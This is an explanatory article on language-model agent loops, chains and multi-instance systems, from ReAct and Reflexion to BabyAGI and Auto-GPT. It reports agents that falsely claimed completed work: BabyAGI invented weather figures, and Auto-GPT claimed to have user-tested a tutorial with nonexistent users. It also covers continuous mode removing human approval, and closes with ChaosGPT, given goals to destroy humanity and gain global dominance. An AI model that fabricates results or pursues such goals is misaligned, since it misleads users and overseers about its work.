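# Language models that prompt themselves and each other: agent loops and multi-instance systems

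## What it means for a model to prompt itself

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text. A chatbot answers a user's prompt and then does nothing until the user types again. Many systems now run without a person writing each prompt. A program calls the model, uses the output, and calls the model again with a prompt that contains what came before, sometimes repeating this cycle for days. Auto-GPT, released in 2023, made the idea widely known.

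Ordinary software makes every call to a model, so saying that a model prompts itself is convenient but loose. The software can take the next prompt from the model's last output or from another running copy of the model, or it can send a prompt on a timer.

### A call that keeps nothing

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single model call in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. Software first converts the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a short word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces output tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. The same prompt can give different answers because the software samples each output token from a range of likely ones. Apart from this randomness, the call is a function from text to text. It doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers learned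 in training), and the model keeps nothing from the call afterwards.

The context window limits how much text one call can handle, counting input and output together. According to *Context windows*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, current Claude models have a window of a million tokens and some older ones have 200,000. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, so a fuller window is not automatically better.

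A chatbot can refer to what a user wrote five minutes ago only because the program around it stores the transcript and sends all of it again with each new message. Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API* instructs developers who call Claude from their own programs to do this, because the interface is stateless by default. Developers may also write Claude's earlier turns themselves. In the guide's sample request, the developer typed the "Hello!" that appears as Claude's first reply. The model's only record of its own past is the text the software supplies. Developers' freedom to write that text is limited, because Anthropic attaches cryptographic signatures to the passages in which Claude reasons before answering and uses them to check that those passages are genuine.

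Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation transcript on its own servers, so the developer sends only the new message. The model still depends on the transcript. A stored transcript expires five minutes after its last request.

Resending everything is wasteful, and Bolin acknowledges that the total amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call carries 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together carry about five million. Prompt caching avoids much of the repeated computation because the provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. Caching is not memory either, since cached text takes up as much of the context window as any other text.

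Because the transcript provides the continuity, one model can serve thousands of conversations at once. Each is an instance, a running conversation or process with its own context. Instances of the same model share only their weights, so software has to copy text from one instance into another's context to make the first one's findings available to the second.

Engineers call the software that does all this the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word broadly, for the software and settings through which a model gets its context, uses tools, keeps state and resumes work. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses it only for the part that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. It uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions.

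### From one call to a loop

To do anything besides writing text, a model needs tools. The harness puts a description of each tool into the prompt, for example a web search that takes a few search words. The model makes a tool call by writing the tool's name and the required details in the agreed format, and the harness carries out the call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness then adds the result to the next prompt as text.

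With that, the loop at the centre of most of these systems fits into six lines:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]
repeat at most 50 times:
    output = model(history)
    add output to history
    if output contains no tool call: stop
    add the result of running the tool call to history
```

The model appears only in the third line. It "chooses" the next step in the sense that its output determines which branch the code takes. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, which in Codex hands control back to the user, or when the count reaches a limit the developer set (50 here, an arbitrary number).

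For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, where the developer doesn't see it. A single request can trigger several searches before a response comes back.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early paper on such loops, give the same thing as a formula. At step *t* the model picks an action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | cₜ), where π, the policy, is the rule that links contexts to actions, and cₜ is the context so far:

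```
cₜ   = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)
cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)
```

Each *o* is an observation, which is text that comes from outside the model. The first is the task, and the later ones are tool results. The second line follows from the first and describes the self-prompting, in which the model's latest action and its result become part of the input for its next action.

Yao and colleagues then widened the set of actions to include plain language, and they call such an action a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the model, so no observation comes back and only the thought is added to the context: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ). This is probably the closest a model gets to literally prompting itself. Because a thought is only text in the context, a person who edits it can change what the model does next.

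### Chain, loop and several instances

A model's output can be fed back in without a loop. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) broke tasks into steps, ran the model separately for each one, and used the output of one step as input to the next. In their main example, the model rewrites blunt feedback on a presentation by a fictional Alex, who puts too much text on slides, wanders between topics and does not engage the audience. A single prompt for the whole job produced an impersonal paragraph without concrete suggestions for all three problems. Their chain first splits the feedback into a list of problems, then runs a separate prompt for suggestions on each, then merges everything into one friendly paragraph. The researchers fixed the order of these five calls beforehand.

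Twenty people tried two tasks with the chain and with an ordinary text box, both running on Google's LaMDA model, and got better results with the chain about 82% of the time. The study was small, and LaMDA was weak at tasks with several parts. A current model would manage Alex's paragraph in one call. The finding about control has held up better. Participants could see what passed between the steps, correct it, and test one step separately when the result was off.

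In a chain, the model has no control over the sequence of steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses this criterion to distinguish "workflows", which follow code paths written by a developer, from "agents", in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. ByteByteGo's *The Agent Loop* emphasizes how a run ends. In a workflow, the developer sets the number of steps before any input arrives, while in an agent, the model's output usually ends the run.

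The line between a chain and a loop can blur. A chain can include a step that sorts its input into categories, each with its own prompt. The model's output then determines which prompt runs next, but only among those someone has already written. Similarly, a loop with one tool and a limit of two turns hardly differs from a chain.

A multi-agent system has two or more loops, each with its own history, and the output of one becomes input to another. Wu and colleagues' three prompts for suggestions also ran separately, without access to one another, but a developer had written the template for all of them. In a common form of multi-agent system, one instance, the orchestrator, divides up the task, writes prompts for other instances (its subagents) and combines their results. Anthropic classifies this form as a workflow, even though the orchestrator decides the subtasks at run time, so the pattern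 does not fit cleanly into either of the company's two categories.

The word "agent" was hard to define even before language models existed. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these models, recalls in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt, reported in 1994, that the question of what an agent is embarrasses researchers on agents just as the question of what intelligence is embarrasses the rest of AI. Willison gathered 211 definitions from people on Twitter before settling on one for large language models (LLMs): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He deliberately leaves open who sets the goal, since another model may do so. Wickham (2026), in *What is an agent?*, adds that each step must depend on the last result, which rules out a program that calls one tool and reports back.

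Other definitions are much wider. The standard AI textbook by Russell and Norvig, which Andrew quotes in *What is an agent?*, counts anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, so a thermostat qualifies. In October 2025 OpenAI told journalists that an agent is a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". Willison complained that this wording was vague, which seems fair. Anyone with the source code can check whether a model's output selects the next step, but "independently" doesn't specify what to check.

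### A daily news summary, built three ways

Suppose someone wants a page of news by email every morning.

A chain that produces a daily news summary might start at seven o'clock, when a program downloads forty headlines from three news sites. The first model call picks five of them. The program fetches those articles, five more calls summarise one each, and a seventh merges the summaries into a page, which the program emails. The chain makes seven calls every day. If an article is behind a paywall, the program fetches a login page and gives that to the model to summarise. Unless the developer planned for this, the chain can't go back for another article.

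The loop version keeps the same clock and task but gives the model tools for searching, fetching pages and sending email. The login page now enters the history as an observation, and the model may well search for the same story elsewhere next. One morning may take twelve calls and the next thirty. The loop can also fail in ways the chain can't, such as chasing updates to a running story until it hits the ceiling, or sending the email twice.

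With several instances, an orchestrator starts three subagents, one each for politics, business and science. Each searches and reads in its own loop and returns a short draft, and the orchestrator merges the drafts. The forty pages the science subagent read never enter the orchestrator's history, which leaves room in its context window. But the subagents can't see each other's transcripts, so if a government cuts its research budget, all three may include the story.

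The distinctions work reasonably well here, although a developer who keeps adding fallbacks to the chain (if there's a login page, pick another article; if that fails too, search) will gradually end up with something close to the loop.

"Self-prompting" has a second, largely unrelated meaning in the research literature. *Self-Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Open-Domain QA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the name for a way of answering factual questions. The model first writes short encyclopedia-style passages, then questions and answers about them, each with a one-sentence explanation. When a real question arrives, software picks ten of these examples and places them before it in the prompt. Across three sets of questions, this raised InstructGPT's share of exactly right answers from 30.7% to 46.2%. The model writes part of its own later prompt, but the steps are fixed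 and the procedure ends with one answer, so it is what Wu and colleagues call a chain.

### Two programs in conversation, 1972

Programs were supplying each other's input half a century before language models could. On 18 September 1972, researchers connected PARRY, Kenneth Colby's simulation of a paranoid patient, to DOCTOR, a version of ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist. PARRY ran at Stanford's AI laboratory and DOCTOR on a machine at the firm BBN, and someone at UCLA had access to both. Cerf (1973) published the transcript as *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (RFC 439), one of the numbered notes that the builders of the early internet circulated.

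Both programs followed rules that people had written, rather than learning from data. The exchange soon became repetitive. PARRY produced the line "I went to the races" six times, and DOCTOR produced "What does that suggest to you?" six times. The exchange ended only because PARRY's rules eventually produced a goodbye, and DOCTOR replied with a bill for $399.29.

Shrager (2026) points out in *PARRY Parries Again* that the DOCTOR of 1972 was a descendant of a later rewrite of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, not the original program. In April 2026, enthusiasts got PARRY running again and had it talk to the original ELIZA. One of them, Rupert Lane, did the job of a harness by copying each line from one program to the other by hand.

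### Four questions about any design

Four questions distinguish these designs more reliably than the word "agent" does: who writes the next prompt, what starts a run, what is carried over, and what stops the run. The answers for the morning news and the two programs of 1972 are as follows.

| | Chain | Loop | Several instances | PARRY and DOCTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the next prompt? | The developer, in templates that earlier output fills in | The harness, from the model's actions and the tool results | The orchestrator for its subagents, and they for it in their drafts | The other program |
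| What starts a run? | The clock | The clock | The clock for the orchestrator, the orchestrator for the rest | A person |
| What is carried over? | One step's output, to the next step | The whole history, until the run ends | Short drafts between instances | The last line, plus whatever each program stored |
| What stops it? | The last step | Output without a tool call, or the ceiling | The orchestrator's final page, or a ceiling | PARRY's goodbye |

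A developer can change one answer without changing the others. If an incoming email instead of the clock starts the news loop, every later step stays the same. None of the three news programs has a record of what it sent the day before, so a story that runs all week may appear each morning as if it were new. Saving yesterday's page to a file and adding it to the first prompt would fix that without changing the model.

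## The basic loop: act, observe, try again

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents, calls ReAct still the dominant design. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, is a 2022 design by Yao and colleagues, whose formula for the growing context appeared above.

Their main model, Google's PaLM, had not been specifically trained to use tools, so the researchers taught it in the prompt. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, they wrote six solved examples by hand, and the model followed the same pattern for a new question. The model could take three actions. A search returned the first five sentences of an article, or similar titles if no such article existed. A lookup returned the page's next sentence containing a given phrase. The third action submitted an answer and ended the run.

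One of the six examples asks for the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends. In shortened form, it runs like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area first, then its elevation | Search "Colorado orogeny" | An episode of mountain building; no word of an eastern sector |
| 2 | Look for the eastern sector on this page | Look up "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
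| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | Search "High Plains" | The name refers to two distinct regions |
| 4 | The American one is meant | Search "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | That is the answer | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | |

The result of step 3 showed that "High Plains" was ambiguous, which a developer writing a fixed chain would have had to know beforehand.

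The thoughts matter as well as the searches. Yao and colleagues gave the model the false claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. When the model reasoned without tools, it asserted that the date was right. When it acted without writing thoughts, it searched for the film but still marked the claim as true. When it did both, it searched, wrote that the film dated from 2007, and rejected the claim.

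### How much ReAct gained

The gains on question answering were modest. ReAct got 27.4% of HotpotQA exactly right, compared with 25.7% for actions without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without tools, so access to Wikipedia lowered the score by two points. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims like the one about the film, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for actions alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone.

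The researchers then read 200 HotpotQA runs to study the errors. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without tools, and none of the failures with ReAct. But faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% without tools. The 47% includes cases where the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions, an error the researchers describe as specific to ReAct. They suspected this happened because they always chose the most likely next token, but they didn't test that. Their best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from using ReAct for up to seven steps and, if it hadn't produced an answer by then, taking a majority vote among answers reasoned without tools.

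ReAct did better on longer tasks. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with goals such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of 134 games, while the version without thoughts completed 45%. In one run without thoughts, the model picked up a knife and tried to clean it before walking to the sink. The game returned a message that nothing had happened, and the model then kept moving between three countertops, repeating the same commands.

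ReAct met every requirement of a shopping request 40.0% of the time in WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. The version without thoughts did so 30.1% of the time, and expert humans did so 59.6% of the time. When asked for apple cinnamon banana chips under 50 dollars, the version without thoughts bought a strawberry banana product for 85 dollars.

It is disputed whether the thoughts explain these results. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld results to the close resemblance between the solved examples in the prompt and the game being tested, and reports that even substituting synonyms in the examples affected performance. This is a serious objection to the experiment by Yao and colleagues, which used examples from the same type of task. It applies less to current agents, which usually work from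 tool descriptions without solved examples.

### Adding a critic

ReAct has no separate step for judging its own work. Two papers from March 2023 added one.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model, M, with three prompts: one to write a draft, one to criticise it and one to revise it. With *x* for the task, *y* for a draft and *f* for feedback, the loop is

```
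y₀   = M(write, x)
fₜ   = M(criticise, x, yₜ)
yₜ₊₁ = M(revise, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)
```

Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the revision prompt so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop stops when the feedback signals that the draft is good enough, or after four rounds. In one example, the model wrote code that added the numbers from 1 to *n* one by one, gave feedback that this was slow and that the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2 would do, and then rewrote the code to use the formula.

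Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, and specific feedback was important. When ChatGPT rewrote text to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

The method barely helped in mathematics, where GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so the feedback could do little to improve them. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to over five percentage points.

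*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) puts the criticism between attempts. An actor, often a ReAct agent, tries the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a model reads the record of it and writes a short note on what went wrong. The actor then starts over with the note in its prompt. The weights stay the same, and the prompt keeps only the latest one to three notes.

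One ALFWorld task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The actor found the mug on desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but went on to desk 2. There it wrote in its reasoning that it had found a lamp, although the game had listed an alarm clock, a bowl, a mug and two pencils. Its attempts to use the lamp failed. The note written afterwards gave the lamp's location as desk 1, and on the second attempt the actor went straight there and succeeded.

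Shinn and colleagues needed only a crude evaluator for most of the progress in their ALFWorld runs. It triggered a note when the same action had produced the same response more than three times, or when an attempt passed 30 actions, so it caught the repetition that Yao and colleagues had seen. The agent completed 130 of the 134 games over 12 rounds of trials. On WebShop, however, the researchers stopped after four trials because the notes weren't helping.

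For programming, the model wrote its own tests and ran them. This raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. The results differed because the model's tests were less reliable on MBPP, where programs that passed them were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues also tested their method with one part removed at a time, using 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding tests without written reflection left the rate at 60%, while adding both raised it to 68%. Adding reflection without tests lowered it to 52%, because the model could not tell whether a program already worked and broke some that did. The rise and the fall were only four problems each, but larger experiments soon found a similar pattern.

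Reflexion also depends on being able to start again. This is easy in a game, but if an agent emails the wrong person, writing a note about the mistake won't unsend the email.

### Correction without new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer, review their answer and answer again, with no outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 school maths problems from GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options on those questions often look plausible, and asking the model to find problems seems to have pushed it towards them.

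When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop the loop, GPT-4's score on the maths rose to 97.5%. They argued that Reflexion had the same advantage. That is fair for its HotpotQA results, where software compared each attempt with the correct answer, but not for HumanEval, where the model wrote the tests.

Huang and colleagues criticized the initial prompt Self-Refine used for one of its tasks, writing text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts. The prompt did not clearly say that all of the concepts had to appear. When they added that instruction, a single call covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with the 67.0% Self-Refine had reported after revision. Revising that draft lowered coverage to 75.1%.

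A year later, the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, the trained model's second attempt at competition maths was 4.4 points more accurate than its first. Training also cut the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones from 15.8% to 1.4%.

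Models may struggle to correct themselves partly because they overlook errors that appear to be their own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 models without reasoning training corrected the error 64.5% less often when it seemed to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. Tsui attributes the gap to training data, in which people rarely write a mistake and then correct it. The gap is smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these even when Tsui presented them as someone else's.

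Models trained to reason often write "Wait" and keep checking after they reach an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight such models on five sets of maths problems. Over 90% of the checks did not change the answer. The text after the first candidate answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Training smaller models on text with more of this checking helped, almost entirely by making their first answers better.

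Newer models do benefit from revising their answers on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3 Pro on some tasks, and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models. The clearest gains were on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check, and revision corrected about 66% of the errors. It turned at most 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on a set of harder reasoning questions. But Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns.

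Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic behind these mixed results. Let *A* be the share of first answers that are correct, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *H* the share of correct answers that it spoils. Then

```
change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H
```

Revision raises accuracy only when *A* is below *R*/(*R* + *H*), so a model that starts out accurate gains only if it rarely spoils correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its correct ones, which put break-even at about 86.5%. Because it started above that, revision lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points, with 122 answers repaired and 159 spoiled.

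Among the 29 open-weight models in the study, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. So the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is now too strong, but their practical advice holds up. A second pass is risky when the model has only its own answer to look at, and much less risky when it can check that answer against something else.

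### From prompt text to trained tool calls

An agent with tools can get new information by acting. In the original ReAct, the model learned both the method and the format of the actions from examples in the prompt. These examples took up space and worked badly with small models. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods.

Yao and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the smaller models on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in correct answers. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four methods, and the 8-billion-parameter model using it outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model. Toolformer, a 2023 system that Albayaydh and colleagues place at the start of this line of work, learned when and how to call calculators and search engines largely without human labels.

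Developers train this skill into current models, so a description of each tool is usually enough. Reasoning models can now also write thoughts without an example to copy.

The coding agent Codex runs this cycle on a software project. If a user asks such an agent to fix a failing test, it may search the code for the function involved, open the file, change a few lines and run the test again. If the test fails, the error message is added to the history, and the model can use it in the next edit. If the test passes, the model writes a final message and the run ends.

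The test here serves the same purpose as Reflexion's evaluator, but within a single run. Nothing resets between attempts, so a bad edit stays in the project until the agent or the user undoes it.

### The price of rereading

Each of those steps makes the next prompt longer. If every step adds *s* tokens and the model rereads the whole history each time, *n* steps read

```
s + 2s + … + ns = s × n(n + 1) / 2
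```

tokens, which is the same sum that Self-Refine's example code computed. For the earlier example of 100 steps at 1,000 tokens each, the exact total is 5.05 million. Two hundred steps read 20.1 million.

Prompt caching makes most of this cheaper. If, for illustration, a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the 5.05 million tokens cost the same as 595,000 at full price, because only 100,000 are new and the other 4.95 million are repeats. That is a saving of 88%. The cost still grows faster than the number of steps, though. A run of 200 steps costs the same as 2.19 million full-price tokens, which is 3.7 times as much for twice the steps.

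Caching doesn't shorten the history, so a long run can still fill the context window. Shortening it requires compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Since the cache works only up to the first changed token, the model must then reprocess everything from that point on. The same happens when a person corrects an early thought halfway through a run.

### Where a single step fails

The kinds of error that Albayaydh and colleagues collect match the parts of the loop well. Most of their measurements date from 2023 to 2025, so the kinds of error are a better guide to current agents than the error rates.

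A model can choose the wrong tool, call one that doesn't exist, or repeat a call whose result it already has. Leading models are now good at choosing a tool for a single request, but they do much worse when they must keep track of a situation over several turns or decide whether to use a tool at all. Larger and more varied collections of tools also generally raise the failure rate. A special output format for calls doesn't prevent all errors. In one category of a standard benchmark, models using such a format made the wrong number of calls far more often than models prompted in ordinary text.

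Models also make mistakes in the arguments they pass to tools, such as misspelt names or values of the wrong type. When a request leaves out something the tool needs, models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking. For example, if a user says "book a table for four" and the booking tool requires a date, the model may well fill in tonight's date.

The loop can recover from some of these mistakes more easily than others. A call to a nonexistent tool normally produces an error message, which becomes the next observation and lets the model correct the call. The invented date produces a confirmation, so nothing in the history marks it as a mistake. Later steps then build on it, which is one way errors compound over a long run.

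Finally, a model can make a good call and misread the result, as with the lamp on desk 2. Yao and colleagues give another example, in which a model was asked which board game came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. It searched for San Marco and got a district of Venice. Its search for About Time found nothing, but it then wrote that About Time was a 2013 film and concluded that San Marco was older. The answer happened to be right, so the run counted as a success.

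## Loops that write their own task lists

In a ReAct loop, a person types in the task and the model chooses only the next action. In spring 2023, two programs had the model write its own tasks as well. On 28 March, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, shared on Twitter the program that became BabyAGI. Two days later, Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the company Significant Gravitas, uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub.

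Both programs began as attempts to automate a business. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that Nakajima had seen people use ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wanted GPT-4 to run a whole company. After a friend named the program BabyAGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Nakajima realised that it would work better as a general task agent. An early version of Richards's prompt gave the model a balance of $100 and the sole goal of increasing its net worth. GPT-4 wrote the paper about Nakajima's program, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, from the program's code.

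### BabyAGI's three prompts

BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks outside the model and calls the model three times per cycle. Nakajima's short version had only 105 lines of code. The version in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which uses LangChain's toolkit for linking prompts, comes down to this:

```
tasks = ["Make a todo list"]
repeat:
    task   = remove the first item from tasks
    result = model(execute, objective, earlier tasks, task)
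    save result
    tasks  = tasks + model(create, objective, result, task, tasks)
    tasks  = model(reorder, objective, tasks)
```

The first prompt has the model carry out one task. The second gives the model the result and the unfinished tasks, and has it write new tasks that don't overlap with the unfinished ones. The third has the model tidy and reorder the list, and the model's output replaces the old list. Each call starts from a fresh prompt that doesn't include a transcript of the run.

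LangChain ran the program with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today". The list developed as follows, with the tasks slightly shortened:

| Place | At the start | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a to-do list | Gather data on the temperature range | Check current conditions |
| 2 | | Collect data on precipitation | Calculate the average temperature |
| 3 | | Analyse the data and create the report | Determine the probability of precipitation |
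| 4 | | Check current conditions | Identify weather warnings |
| 5 | | Publish the report | Research historical patterns |
| 6 | | | Compare the temperature range with the historical average |
| 7 | | | Collect data on precipitation |
| 8 | | | Analyse the data and create the report |
| 9 | | | Publish the report |

In the first cycle, the model wrote a four-item to-do list, and the second prompt turned it into five tasks. In the second cycle, the model was given the task of gathering temperature data. It said it had done so and reported a range of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It had no weather service or any other tool, so it had made the figures up. LangChain describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

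The second cycle removed one task and added five. One of the new tasks, on the probability of precipitation, largely repeats one already on the list. The task of creating the report, which is the whole objective, dropped from third to eighth.

If each cycle adds *k* tasks, the length of the list after *n* cycles is

```
L(n) = 1 + n(k − 1)
```

If *k* is five, the list has 9 tasks after two cycles and 201 after fifty. It shrinks only if the model adds fewer than one task per cycle on average, and the program makes that unlikely. The second prompt always asks for new tasks, and the third contains the instruction "Do not remove any tasks." LangChain's code treats every non-blank line of the model's answer as a task, so even a reply that no further tasks were needed would be added to the list.

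In a third cycle, the model checked current conditions and gave the day's range as 60 to 70 degrees, contradicting its earlier figures. A likely reason is that the code saves every result but later retrieves only the names of earlier tasks for the first prompt. The model therefore had a record that it had gathered temperature data, but not the data itself.

The run ended after three cycles, without a weather report, because LangChain had set that as the maximum. Without a maximum, the program has no stop condition, so even an empty task list would not end it.

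Nakajima later made a variant called BabyCatAGI in which the task list doesn't keep growing. According to the software company E2B, the model creates tasks only once and then works through them. This version also has a search tool, so the model can look things up instead of generating text as if it had.

### Goals, thoughts and commands in Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT is closer to ReAct. It uses one long prompt, which the harness sends at every step along with recent messages. The prompt starts with a name, a role and a set of goals from the user. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the agent is Story-GPT and its one goal is to write a short story about flowers. In *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), the goals are to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses.

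The rest of the prompt is mostly the same for every user. It limits short-term memory to about 4,000 words and tells the model to save important information to files. It lists about twenty commands, including ones for searching the web, writing files, running Python programs, starting helper agents and declaring the task complete. It also instructs the model to criticise its own behaviour constantly and to use as few steps as possible.

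The model must answer in a fixed format. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, printed a step from an agent whose job was to build a to-do-list website with Vue, a set of tools for web programming. In shortened form:

| Field | Model's output |
|---|---|
| Thoughts | Check for updates to Vue, then start on the website |
| Reasoning | The newest stable version has the latest features and fixes |
| Plan | Check for updates; install any; create the website |
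| Criticism | None |
| Command | Search Google for "VueJS latest version update" |

The plan serves as Auto-GPT's task list, and the model writes a new one at each step. The harness carries out only the command, so the model can drop a plan one step after making it. The model writes its criticism in the same output as the command, before seeing any result. Like the models that reviewed their own maths answers without outside help, it has no new information to judge by.

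For longer runs, Auto-GPT could store text in a local file or a database and retrieve passages that seemed relevant to the current step.

By default, the program paused before each command. Typing "y" approved one command, "y -N" approved the next N, and "n" ended the run. The user could also type feedback for the model. Continuous mode removed the pause. The *Auto-GPT* README advised against this mode, calling it potentially dangerous because the AI might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". A later user guide for the project, now spelled AutoGPT, repeats the warning.

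The difference between approving commands and running in continuous mode was smaller than the warning suggests, because a user could type "y -100" to approve a hundred commands after seeing only the first.

### What users found

Auto-GPT collected 44,000 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, in seven days. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger thezvi asked what it had accomplished and answered "Nothing, absolutely nothing", but conceded that some people found it useful for market research.

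A reviewer at Tom's Hardware tried both programs and found no practical use that either handled well. The best Auto-GPT session took 45 minutes and dozens of steps to produce a three-page website for a fictional web design company. The reviewer had specified that the company collects no user data, but the site's privacy policy listed personal information the company might collect. The home page also praised a nonexistent team of experienced developers.

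In another session, Auto-GPT produced a Windows tutorial and wrote that it would test the text on a sample group of users. About ten seconds later, it wrote that it had refined the tutorial based on their feedback, but there were no users and the text had barely changed.

The reviewer complained that a human designer would have asked for more details about the company. But Auto-GPT's standard prompt included an instruction to make decisions without seeking user assistance, so the prompt was at least partly to blame. The reviewer also wrote that users couldn't adjust the work midway. That was true of BabyAGI but not quite true of Auto-GPT, which accepted written feedback at every pause.

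When the reviewer asked BabyAGI for five Windows tutorials, it wrote the first, changed the whole task list, and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps before. It kept doing this until the reviewer stopped it by hand. This behavior is to be expected, since the program lets the model replace the list in every cycle without showing it a record of the run.

Xiao describes tweets about Auto-GPT runs that were still looping after a whole night. In April 2023, Fast Company Middle East quoted a developer who said of the agents, "They get confused." The agents could not recognise that they had already done something.

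Xiao blamed the loops on Auto-GPT having too few commands and on the models being poor at dividing a problem into parts that those commands could handle. The models might also solve overlapping parts twice. BabyAGI could also divide a problem badly. When Tom's Hardware tested it with its default objective, solving world hunger, its first list of six tasks included working with world governments and establishing food banks, which a program on a home computer could not do.

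All this cost money. Xiao assumed that each step filled GPT-4's window of 8,000 tokens, with 6,400 in the prompt and 1,600 in the output:

```
6,400 × $0.03/1,000 + 1,600 × $0.06/1,000 = $0.288 per step
50 steps × $0.288 = $14.40
```

Xiao considered fifty steps typical for a small task. Xiao's cost estimate is high, since a half-full context window would cost half as much and GPT-3.5 was far cheaper. The reviewer at Tom's Hardware thought a single request might cost less than a cent. Xiao also complained that Auto-GPT could not save a successful sequence of steps for reuse, a problem at any price. A user who paid for it to work out how to find a Christmas recipe had to pay for the same steps again to find one for Thanksgiving.

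Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, considered accidental charges the most immediate risk of these programs. He also thought later systems of this kind might be hard to control.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, someone used Auto-GPT to set up an agent called ChaosGPT and switched on continuous mode. Its goals included "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality".

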